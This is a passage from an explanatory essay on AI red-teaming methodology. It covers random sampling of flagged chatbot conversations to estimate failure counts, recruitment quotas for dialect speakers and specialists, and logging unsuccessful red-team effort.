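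Random sampling can also help estimate how common a failure is once a red team has discovered it. Suppose a company has a million conversations in a month and writes software that flags 10,000 of them as likely examples of the failure. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, and find the failure in 50. That suggests about 1,000 failures among all the flagged conversations. They also read 3,000 of the other 990,000 and find none, so by the rule of three there could be up to about 990 more.

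The company can then report that there were probably between 1,000 and 2,000 failures, ignoring the random error in the first figure. If it had read only flagged conversations, it would not have known how many failures the software missed, a weakness of the study of the mental health chatbot Ash. If all 3,500 conversations it read had been a simple random sample, it would have found only about four to seven failures and learned little about them.

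Recruitment quotas can widen a directed search by reserving places for speakers of different languages, specialists in the relevant field and members of groups that the model might harm. Suppose that only people who know a certain dialect can recognise a particular failure, and each has an independent 20% chance of finding it. Ten speakers would have an 89% chance of finding it between them, while a thousand red-teamers who don't know the dialect would miss it. A quota does not make the team representative, because the members still volunteer, and it can't recruit real criminals. Companies can partly make up for the lack of criminals by hiring experts and giving them the time and tools that a serious attacker would have.

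The evidence for quotas is still indirect. A better test would give insiders and outsiders the same model, instructions and time, then have a mixed panel rate all the conversations without knowing who produced them. Companies that recruit people to search for insults against their own group should budget for psychological support.

Finally, red teams need to record unsuccessful work, because without that record a low count of failures is as uninformative as it is in a bug bounty. A participant who tries for 40 hours and finds nothing may never file a report. Companies can log each person's queries and working time automatically, and can also record their relevant experience, the instructions they received and which questions they attempted. Companies should also fix the end date in advance, or at least report when each failure was found, because the results from the first five days of Anthropic's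 public test would have led readers to the opposite conclusion from the results of the last two.
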